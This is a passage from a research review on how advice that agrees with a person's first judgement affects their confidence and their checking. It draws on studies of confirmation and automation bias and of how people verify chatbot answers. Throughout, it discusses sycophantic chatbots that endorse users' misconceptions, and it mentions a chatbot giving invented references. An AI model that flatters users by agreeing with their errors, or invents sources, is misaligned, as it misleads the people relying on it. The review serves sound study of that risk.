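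Turning over another card is much like opening another source. A retest is a weaker check, because it can catch a mistake in how someone carried out the test but can't show that the test itself is unsound. Asking the chatbot again has a similar limit. Still, in both experiments an unwelcome conclusion led people to test it further. The logic problems leave that part of selective checking uncertain.

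### Checks that can only come back yes

People can also check a great deal and stay wrong. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, the experimenter said whether it fitted. Participants announced the rule once they felt highly confident. (Batista and Griffiths later adapted this task for their experiment with chatbots.)

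The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 participants found it without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and get a yes each time. More tests like these would never reveal the mistake, because every set that fits their idea also fits the real rule. They would find out they were wrong if they tried a set that their idea excludes, such as 1, 2, 3, because the experimenter would say yes to that too.

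Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, in which people try cases that fit their idea. People are usually advised to try to refute their own ideas, and testing cases that fit can be a good way to do that.

In an invented example, a factory has made 1,000 kettles, of which 100 are faulty. A manager thinks the faulty kettles are exactly the 100 made on Tuesday. In fact, only 50 of Tuesday's kettles are faulty, and the other 50 faulty ones are among the 900 made on other days. If the manager tests a Tuesday kettle, there is a 50% chance that it works, which would refute the theory. A kettle from another day would refute the theory by being faulty, and the chance of that is only 50 in 900, or about 6%. The positive test, which is to test a Tuesday kettle, is therefore nine times as likely to expose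 the mistake.

Now suppose that 600 kettles are faulty, including all of Tuesday's. The manager's theory is then too narrow, as most people's theories are in Wason's task. Testing Tuesday's kettles will never refute it, but testing a kettle from another day has a 500 in 900 chance of doing so, or about 56%. Positive tests work well when a property is rare and the theory wrongly includes many cases, but they can't reveal the error when the theory's only fault is that it leaves cases out.

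The manager can't always tell which situation applies, because a run of faulty Tuesday kettles would turn up whether the theory was correct or too narrow. Similarly, a user who checks a chatbot's answer by searching for "3% chance the null hypothesis is true" consults an outside source, but searching for the definition of a p-value is much more likely to show that the belief is wrong.

Wason's experimenter, unlike a sycophantic chatbot, also answered truthfully every time. The wrong theories survived because of the questions people chose to ask.

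### Advisers who agree

Most people can't test each of an adviser's answers, so they have to judge the adviser in some other way. One obvious clue is how often the adviser agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) studied what happens when people rely on this clue.

Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. They stated their confidence, heard an adviser's opinion in a recorded voice, and then gave a final answer and a new confidence rating. The advisers were simulated, so Pescetelli and Yeung could control exactly when an adviser agreed with a participant. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep participants correct about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual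 answers.

In the first experiment, the advisers' answers were independent of the participants', so agreement was a fair guide to accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of trials, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. Participants who received no feedback changed their confidence more in response to the more accurate advisers, although the difference in their stated trust fell just short of statistical significance.

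The second experiment, with 46 participants, removed that link by using four advisers who were accurate on either 80% or 60% of trials and agreed with the participant on either 80% or 60%. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two by Bayes' rule.

| | Accurate, agrees often | Accurate, agrees less | Inaccurate, agrees often | Inaccurate, agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the participant is right | 93% | 79% | 79% | 64% |
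| Agrees when the participant is wrong | 50% | 17% | 83% | 50% |
| Chance the participant is right, given agreement | 81% | 92% | 69% | 75% |
| Chance the participant is right, given disagreement | 25% | 38% | 75% | 63% |

The inaccurate adviser who agrees often is the closest match here to a sycophantic chatbot. This adviser's agreement should slightly lower a participant's confidence, from 70% to 69%, because the adviser agrees a little more often when the participant is wrong. Agreement from the accurate adviser who agrees less often is the most informative, raising the chance that the participant is right from 70% to 92%.

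For participants without feedback, how often an adviser agreed with them accounted for about 18% of the variation in their trust ratings, by a standard measure of effect size, and accuracy had no detectable effect. For participants who heard the error tone, accuracy accounted for about 20% and agreement for about 6%. So people gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them more often, even when they had the information to see that two advisers were equally accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that confirmation bias may be the reason.

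The researchers also measured influence, meaning how far the advice moved a participant's confidence. Among participants without feedback, accuracy had a borderline effect on influence, smaller than the effect of agreement. These participants may have used their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. People are usually surer when they are right, so an adviser who contradicts them mainly when they feel unsure is probably a good one. The experiment showed clearly that feedback made trust ratings depend on accuracy, but with 23 people in each group, it could not establish that feedback weakened the effect of agreement.

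The third experiment showed a drawback of using one's own confidence in this way. All three advisers were right on about 70% of trials and agreed with the participant on about 58%, but they differed in when they agreed. When the participant was right, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if unsure. The "anti-bias" adviser did the opposite, and the third adviser agreed equally often in both cases. Participants without feedback gave the bias-sharing adviser the highest trust ratings, although its lead over the anti-bias adviser was too small to be reliable. With feedback, the order reversed, and participants trusted the anti-bias adviser clearly more than the bias-sharing one.

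If people give an adviser more credit for agreeing with them when they feel sure, a chatbot gains the most credit by endorsing misconceptions that its users have never thought to doubt.

Pescetelli and Yeung gave feedback on every trial or on none. Someone who checks only after a disagreement learns the truth on just some trials, and it would be useful to know how that person's trust develops. The example based on Gentzkow and Shapiro suggests that they would come to trust the agreeable adviser more.

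### Nearby estimates and redundant opinions

Schultze and colleagues studied how people use advice that agrees more or less closely with their own first estimate of a number. According to the summary in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), advice close to the first estimate raises confidence even when it barely changes the estimate. This effect shrinks as the distance grows and eventually disappears.

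It can be reasonable to grow more confident in an answer without changing it. Suppose you guess that 400 people are at a concert and a friend, who hasn't heard your guess, says 410. You have little reason to change your number but some reason to trust it more. If the friend heard your guess first, their answer is much weaker evidence. As with the p-value user, an experimenter who compared only your first and final answers would miss the increase in confidence.

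Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) studied what they called spurious consensus, in which several opinions agree because they are not independent. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the study found that people place confidence in redundant opinions that agree and discount independent opinions that conflict, so their confidence does not match their accuracy.

In the concert example, three friends who heard your guess of 400 might say 390, 405 and 410, while three strangers who guessed independently might say 340, 450 and 520. The friends sound more convincing, but they are mostly repeating your guess. The strangers disagree more because they made three separate attempts at the answer, and if the true figure is 440, their average of about 437 is close to it. Someone who asks a chatbot the same leading question three times, or asks three chatbots that all lean towards the user,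 gets answers like the friends'.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily make people think harder, either. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could adjust a bet on their own answer after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it, and they considered the strength of the partner's opinion only when the partner agreed. If people treat a confident objection much like a hesitant one, some will ignore a correction that should have led them to check a source. Agreement has a similar effect on confidence when the advice comes from a machine.

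### What the participants could check

In Pescetelli and Yeung's task, the dots disappeared before the adviser gave an opinion, so participants could change their answer or their confidence but couldn't look again. The results, like the findings on nearby estimates and spurious consensus, concern trust, confidence and changes of opinion. They support the claim that agreement can make people more confident in a wrong answer, but they can't show that it reduces checking, because participants had no opportunity to check.

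Ditto and Lopez recorded people seeking further evidence, and found that they sought more when they disliked the conclusion. Evans and colleagues' acceptance rates measure only what people concluded. Their recordings of people thinking aloud come closer to measuring checking, and the difference in those recordings was about three percentage points. Wason recorded every test people made, but his experimenter never gave an opinion on their theories, so the task can't show whether agreement or contradiction would have changed how much they tested.

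## Experiments in which AI advice agrees or conflicts with a first judgement

Research on how people use automated advice grew out of aviation. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes how, in the late 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues gave people automated aids that conflicted with other indicators, so that they had to choose which to follow.

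Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The p-value user's mistake has elements of both, since the chatbot endorses the wrong figure and doesn't indicate that anything needs attention.

### Wrong advice without a first judgement

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. For each mammogram, the supposed AI suggested one of the standard categories for grading how suspicious a scan looks. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make it seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

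When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%, so even experts followed a good deal of bad advice. The size of the effect may not carry over to real screening, because no patients were at risk and the AI was wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use.

These figures don't isolate the effect of agreement, because nobody recorded the radiologists' judgements before they saw the AI's suggestions. Suppose a radiologist would rate 60 of 100 mammograms correctly alone, but only 20 when the AI's suggestions are all wrong. Of the 80 errors, about 40 are on mammograms the radiologist would have rated correctly alone. The rest are on mammograms they would have got wrong anyway, where the AI may sometimes have suggested the category they already had in mind, which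 would be false confirmation.

Sánchez also reviews an experiment on omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors. Still, the result suggests that the absence of a warning can be enough to make people look less carefully.

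To study agreement itself, an experimenter has to record people's answers before they see the advice, and then vary whether the advice matches.

### A second opinion on a diagnosis

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did this with 81 people, most of them under 35 and none of them selected for medical knowledge. Each participant read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one they chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then heard a spoken recommendation that they took to come from an AI. The researchers had written a two- or three-sentence case for every diagnosis in advance, so the software could confirm four of each person's choices and contradict the other four. Participants then chose and rated their confidence again. (The main purpose was to compare a human-like voice with a machine-like one, which made no detectable difference.)

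| | AI confirmed the first choice | AI contradicted the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The researchers didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so they couldn't count how often the AI confirmed a mistaken one. But participants changed only 4 of the 324 choices that the AI confirmed. If a fifth of those choices (about 65) were mistaken, participants kept at least 61 of those mistakes.

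The experiment doesn't show that the AI's agreement preserved them. Every participant heard a recommendation on every case, so nobody knows how often people would have changed their minds if they had answered the same question twice without one. If that figure is also about 1%, agreement prevented hardly any changes of mind compared with having no AI. The experiment shows only that agreement and contradiction have very different effects.

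### Why confidence rose more than it fell

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that their results reflect confirmation bias as well as automation bias. Someone who deferred to the AI would change their diagnosis after a contradiction and keep it after a confirmation, as many participants did. But the researchers say that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gained after a confirmation. Participants gained almost a full point and lost almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias.

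This argument has a problem, because people who switch are rating their confidence in a different diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives a 60% chance to the diagnosis they chose and 20% to each of the other two. They believe the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 0.42/0.48, or about 88%. If the AI names one of the other diagnoses, that one becomes the most likely at 54%, so the user should switch to it. An unbiased user's confidence in whichever diagnosis they choose would therefore rise by 28 points after agreement and fall by only 6 after contradiction.

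The participants who didn't switch are better evidence. In the same example, a user who started at 80% should keep their diagnosis after a contradiction, but their confidence should drop to about 59%. A confirmation should raise it to 95%, which is a smaller change. In the experiment, people who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost only 0.36 points of confidence on average, much less than the 0.96 that people gained after a confirmation.

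That looks like giving too little weight to unwelcome advice. But the people who kept their diagnosis were probably those who trusted the AI least, and its agreement might not have impressed them much either. The comparison is also rough because a seven-point rating isn't a probability.

An experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite, also found that people grew more certain when AI advice agreed with their initial judgement. This rise in confidence seems reliable, whatever its cause. It is the part of the result most relevant to the p-value user, whose answer doesn't change.

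### What the extra seconds measure

People took 2.7 seconds after hearing agreement and 6.0 seconds after hearing disagreement. They may have checked less when they heard agreement, but the times alone don't show this.

But thinking for longer doesn't necessarily mean checking. Timing started when the three options reappeared, after the recommendation had ended. Participants who had heard the AI agree only needed to press the same option again. Those who had heard it disagree had to compare two diagnoses and judge the AI's reasons, which takes longer even for someone who ends up accepting its answer. Participants had no source to open during the task, and three extra seconds would hardly be enough to find one.

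The averages also include time when people weren't paying attention. Participants worked unsupervised in a web browser and took more than 30 seconds on 7 of the 648 trials, with a maximum of 172 seconds. The estimated times were 2.6 and 4.7 seconds in a statistical model less sensitive to such delays.

More time to decide can still help. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people who had 25 seconds for a decision disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people who had 10. Extra thought presumably helps when users already have the information they need to spot the error, and the p-value user doesn't have it.

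Response time alone doesn't show whether someone checked an answer. A person who is good at arithmetic can check a simple calculation by redoing it in three seconds, while someone else may hesitate for a minute without opening a source. A study of checking would have to record what people did during that time.

### When the AI shares an expert's mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI model that made real mistakes, whereas the symptom experiment used scripted advice and had no right answers. The participants were 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on others.

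For final estimates that were wrong by more than five percentage points, the researchers calculated how much weight specialists gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of a mistaken first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the specialist's own had 0.25. When the AI's estimate was further away, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's and 0.47 for the specialist's own. Average confidence was also higher when the AI's estimate was close, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.2.

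So the specialists appear to have relied on the AI more when it shared their error. But the researchers counted a case as false confirmation only if the specialist's final answer was still wrong. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the specialist first says 55% and the AI says 60%. If the specialist's final answer is 57%, the case counts. If the specialist looks again and answers 42%, which is close enough to be treated as correct, the case drops out of the analysis. The weights therefore cover only mistakes that specialists didn't correct, so we can't use them to estimate how often agreement prevented a correction.

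The two-week gap stopped the specialists from repeating answers they remembered, but it also means they may not have noticed that the AI agreed with their earlier estimate. They might have started from a different number on the second viewing. Confidence could also differ because of the images, since a clearer image would tend to bring the specialist's and the AI's estimates closer together and make the specialist more confident.

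Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections, first alone and then with an AI. When the AI confirmed a wrong judgement, almost none of them revised it, and these false confirmations made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, reasoning that rushed people fall back on what they already believe. They gave the specialists a ten-second countdown for half the images, but the bias seemed weaker under time pressure. For each extra point between the AI's estimate and the specialist's first estimate, the final answer was about 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it.

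Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as weaker confirmation bias, but a simpler explanation is that rushed specialists relied more on the AI whether or not it agreed with them. Someone who always gives the AI 35% of the weight ends up 0.65 points away from it for every point of initial distance. If that weight rises to 44% for every image, the figure falls to 0.56, even though the person still treats agreement and disagreement the same way. A separate measure of reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. The researchers also suggest that automation bias may take over when people are short of time.

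If so, a rushed user would be more open to both correction and bad advice, but this openness does not help when the AI shares the user's mistake.

### Trusting a model because it agrees

Agreement can also affect how people answer later questions. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin had 301 people predict whether one person on a speed date wanted to see the other again. Participants read about the pair, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They never learned whether their own predictions or the model's were correct.

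People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 questions and had mostly given the same answer to each. The majority answer was right on 14 questions and wrong on 6. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions to agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the questions, but the predictions were right on 14 in every case.

| | 40% agreement | 70% agreement | 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
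| Questions the model gets right, out of 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Majority's mistakes it contradicts, out of 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Majority's right answers it contradicts, out of 14 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

With the 40% model, a selective checker who gave the majority answers would check 12 answers and find all 6 of their mistakes. With the equally accurate 100% model, they would check nothing and keep all 6 mistakes.

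Participants trusted the models in the opposite order. All three versions made the same predictions on 10 further questions, which were chosen because people felt unsure about them. When participants' first answers differed from the model's, those who had used the 100% model switched to its answer more often than those who had used the 40% model, by about half a standard deviation. This was true both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Those who had used the 100% model had also come to think it more accurate and competent.

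This matches what Pescetelli and Yeung found with human advisers. Without feedback, it was fairly reasonable for people to judge a model by how much it agreed with them. But someone who is confidently wrong will trust a model less for disagreeing, even when that model could have helped.

Lu and Yin then ran the experiment with 466 new people and told them the model's accuracy on the first 20 questions, which was either 50% or 80%. Only this accuracy clearly affected how much people then relied on the model. Among people told that the model was 80% accurate, a model that had agreed with them more often seemed to have slightly less influence, although the difference was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt their own ability. People in the 80% group still rated the model as more competent when it had agreed with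 them more often.

Seeing a single accuracy figure therefore removed most of the effect that the AI's agreement had on people's behaviour. Chatbot users seldom get such a figure for the kinds of question they ask, and they can't work one out by checking answers selectively.

In a third experiment, with 402 people, the model's disagreement on questions that people felt sure about reduced their later reliance on it, but only if they had also felt sure about the questions on which it agreed with them.

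### An experiment that found much less

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, looked for the same effect and mostly didn't find it. (Homophily is the tendency to favour people like oneself.) Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. In the first half of the experiment, an algorithm agreed with them on 1, 5 or 9 of 10 hard cases. Only some participants learned the true outcome after each case.

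In the second half, participants showed no clear tendency to rely more on an algorithm that had agreed with them more often. Without feedback, those who had experienced 5 agreements relied on it somewhat more than those who had experienced 1, but 9 agreements brought no further increase. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have found the algorithm redundant when it nearly always agreed with them.

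Agreement raised people's confidence in their own predictions, but only when they got no feedback. On a five-point scale, people who had experienced 5 agreements rated their confidence 0.38 points higher than those who had experienced 1. Confidence was another 0.17 points higher after 9 agreements, though this result was borderline. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, below the 50% expected from guessing.

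Several differences could explain why agreement affected reliance in one experiment but barely did in the other. Lu and Yin used questions on which people felt confident, whereas Fogliato and colleagues used hard cases, where disagreement is less likely to make an algorithm look incompetent. Fogliato and colleagues also told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of defendants given a 70% chance of rearrest were rearrested. That may have had the same effect as Lu and Yin's accuracy figure. Their experiment was also long and complicated, and 369 of the 862 participants failed its attention checks, leaving 493 spread over 18 conditions, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

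Even so, it's a reason not to assume that people always come to depend on a machine that agrees with them. They may instead become more confident in themselves. That could be just as harmful for a user with a mistaken belief, because people who trust their own judgement have little reason to check it.

### Advice to professionals

Professionals have more knowledge to judge advice with, and the evidence suggests that they use it. Selten and colleagues ran an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers in which a mock AI system recommended where to go to intercept fleeing suspects. Only one of the two locations matched what officers had said in interviews about how such suspects behave. For instance, officers expected suspects who had robbed a cash machine to use the nearby motorway.

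Officers rated their trust in recommendations that fitted professional judgement at about 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.7 to 5.0 for the others, a real but modest gap. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Even recommendations that went against professional judgement scored above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already think.

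It also isn't clear that trusting the motorway recommendation more was a bias. If experienced officers know that these suspects usually take the motorway, a recommendation to go there is more likely to be right. And the researchers based the match on interviews, so they didn't know what each officer would have chosen before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw a mock AI recommendation. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues add that psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion.

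That scepticism is useful when the expert is right, but not when the expert shares a common misconception.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both biases in a different way. They asked 605 Dutch citizens to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had.

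Only about 12% of participants in each group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. Most followed the written evaluation instead. A second study, with 904 people, again found no significant difference between algorithm and consultants, so there was no sign that people defer to machines more than to human experts. (Sánchez cites a medical experiment with a similar result, in which the same wrong advice did about as much harm whether physicians believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.)

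These participants had the conflicting evidence beside the score, and most used it. That is encouraging, but the p-value user would have to look for a second source.

The second study also tested what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan-sounding name. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% when all the names were typically Dutch. The difference just reached significance in a one-sided test. Nearly all of it came from participants who thought human consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the study was too small to show that the effect differed between the consultant and algorithm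 groups.

In a third study, 1,345 civil servants did the opposite. They were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if the name sounded Moroccan, and less likely to follow the score if it came from an algorithm. The survey went out just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. The officials also differed from the earlier participants in age and occupation, so the scandal may not fully explain the result.

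None of these studies recorded participants' first judgements. They tested whether advice matched a stereotype people might hold, which is a fairly weak substitute for a specific belief someone has just typed into a chatbot.

### Automation bias or confirmation bias

Neither bias alone can explain these results. Participants in the symptom experiment switched diagnosis 46% of the time when the AI contradicted them. They would have switched nearly every time if they simply deferred to AI, and almost never if they simply defended their first judgement. The pathologists, too, gave roughly equal weight to their own judgement and the AI's when the two were far apart.

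The evidence for deference is the stronger of the two. Radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues gave many more wrong ratings when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and people with no medical training gave up nearly half of their diagnoses after two or three sentences from a machine. Deference may not be specific to automation, though, because people seem to treat human experts in much the same way.

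Confirmation bias is harder to establish, because a sensible person also trusts advice more when it fits what they know and becomes more confident when a second opinion agrees. This reasoning could explain most of the results that researchers have offered as evidence of confirmation bias. The clearest exceptions are the small loss of confidence among people who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it, and perhaps the greater scepticism of self-described experts.

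Deference, confirmation bias and ordinary reasoning all lead people to accept an AI's answer when it endorses their mistaken belief, so the distinction makes little difference in that case. It matters more for what would have happened if the AI had corrected them. If someone would have switched to the AI's answer, its agreement deprives them of a correction but doesn't reduce their own checking. In the symptom experiment, this could describe up to 46% of contradicted choices. In the other 54%, people kept their first diagnosis, and we don't know how many of them would have looked it up at home with a search engine.

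### Agreement that the user brings about

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when the AI would agree. In the symptom experiment, random assignment determined which choices the AI confirmed, so the differences can't have arisen because the AI agreed mainly on easy cases. But agreement that a user prompts by typing in a belief differs from scripted agreement in ways that could make its effect stronger or weaker.

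When an experiment scripts the AI's advice at random, the AI is as likely to agree with a wild guess as with a firm belief. A sycophantic chatbot responds to what the user says, so it may agree most readily when the user sounds sure. The average result from a scripted experiment could therefore understate the effect on people with strong misconceptions.

The scripted AI also contradicted people half the time, which gave them reason to treat its agreement as evidence that they were right. A chatbot that agreed with everything might eventually lose that credibility, although the people who used Lu and Yin's most agreeable model showed no sign of this over 20 questions.

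Perhaps most importantly, participants in the symptom experiment had no obvious reason to think that the AI's recommendation depended on their answer. The recommendation referred to the patient's symptoms, so it seemed like an independent second opinion. A chatbot user who writes "that's 3%, isn't it?" knows that the chatbot has read their guess, and could therefore in principle give its agreement less weight. Testing whether users do this requires experiments with chatbots that adapt to them.

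Fogliato and colleagues came closest to reproducing this kind of dependence. They trained two algorithms of similar accuracy that disagreed on the hard cases. After a participant answered, the software chose which algorithm's prediction to show, depending on whether it needed to agree or disagree with the answer. Every prediction was genuine, and the researchers could truthfully say it came from a well-calibrated model. But when nine out of ten predictions agreed with a participant, they mostly repeated the participant's own answers, and participants in this group who got no feedback became more confident in their own ability.

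## What people report and do when they check chatbot answers

Most of those experiments gave participants no sources to open. Outside the laboratory, people who doubt a chatbot's answer can search the web in seconds, so everyday use is a better test of the claim's first step, that people check more often when an answer contradicts them. Researchers have asked everyday users about their habits, watched them work, logged the pages they visited and analysed their conversations.

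### What people say they do

In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

One respondent checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear", and another followed a gut instinct when an answer seemed strange. But a quarter of the participants said that whether they checked depended on how serious a mistake would be for them. They might check an answer for a university essay but not one about general knowledge.

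One respondent combined several of these reasons into a rule: they were more likely to check if a mistake would have a large impact, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. The user with the p-value question meets the first condition, because a mistake in a report for work matters. But they don't meet the other two, because they think they already know what a p-value is and the chatbot's answer seems logical to them. By this rule, someone who had never heard of p-values would be more likely to look the term up.

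People probably overstate how often they check chatbot answers. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. Some of their own respondents said they always verified answers but also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. It's also easier to remember looking something up than the times it didn't seem necessary, which are the times that matter most here.

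### Researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched people as they worked, so they didn't have to rely on participants' memories. The 11 PhD students and 5 postdoctoral researchers each spent half an hour thinking aloud while using a chatbot for a research task they had already planned. They knew the study was about looking for information, but not that it was about verification.

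All 16 participants judged answers partly by what they already knew. Two decided to check when they thought the chatbot had credited a claim to the wrong source. When an answer fitted what they knew, participants often decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. One participant, who was looking for ideas about race and feminist movements, recognised the concept of intersectionality in the reply. They accepted the reply and planned to visit a digital library later. These cases support the first step better than the survey does, because they link particular checks to particular conflicts between an answer and what the participant already knew.

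But participants didn't always check when they noticed a conflict. Six saw inaccuracies and carried on, including one who spotted that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model and decided it made no difference. Participants also checked for other reasons, such as a bold claim with no reference or a summary that didn't sound like the paper's authors.

Not knowing a subject could lead people either to question a chatbot's answer or to accept it. A participant who was new to a research method asked the chatbot where its ideas came from, but later accepted a term as useful because it was unfamiliar. Participants checked some summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read, where they had no judgement of their own for the summary to contradict.

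One successful check could also lead someone to stop checking. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up a quotation, found both halves of it in the same paragraph of the paper, and didn't check the next two.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. This saves time if they do check later, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that they may never reach that point. The p-value user might reach it when writing the report, but by then the 3% may feel like something they have always known.

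The checks had mixed success. Most often, participants opened the original source and looked for the claim, which was slow. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found a match only after dropping "theory". Others found nothing because the chatbot had reworded the passage. Another participant asked three times for sources and got invented references in a convincing academic format. Yet another dismissed a paper because the AI tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

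Visani Scozzi and colleagues also count it as verification when a user asks the same chatbot again. One participant was reassured when two chatbots gave similar answers, although chatbots often share errors. Another, who didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic, properly checked its example by recalculating it with a programming tool.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe most quick decisions not to verify. This limitation matters a great deal here because someone who reads an answer they agree with may move on without saying anything.

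### When AI disagrees with a radiologist

Even experts don't always investigate a disagreement. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without explanations, which made the radiologists less certain.

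In one department, the radiologists worked to understand how the AI's result related to their own, including when the two contradicted each other, and they regularly used the AI's result in their final judgement. Radiologists in the other two departments faced the same kind of contradiction but didn't examine it further, and the AI's results didn't become part of their decisions.

A chatbot that corrects the 3% reading would explain why that reading is wrong, and the user could compare the explanation with a textbook. The radiologists in that hospital had less information to work with, so contradiction may prompt more checking among chatbot users than it did among them.

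### A log of the pages people opened

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did when they could look anything up. They gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror; the right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

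Eighty-two participants opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for only some. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to their checking. By a standard calculation from the published figures, differences between people account for about 90% of the variation in checking that the researchers' other measures left unexplained.

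This is the best evidence that selective checking is not a general habit. If people decided separately whether to check each answer, more of them would probably check some and skip others.

However, an answer can be wrong without contradicting the user. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 already think the answer is dolphins, 20 think it is elephants and 60 have no idea, and that people check only when the chatbot contradicts them. Whichever of the two answers the chatbot gives, the 20 people who believe the other one will check. The checking rate is 20% either way, so the chatbot's answer would seem to make no difference, even though a contradiction prompted every check.

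Yazan and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't record anyone's first judgement. The chatbot's answer appeared with the question, so participants had little chance to form a view of their own. Many probably had no view beforehand, since they rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7. The study therefore can't show whether agreement suppressed checking.

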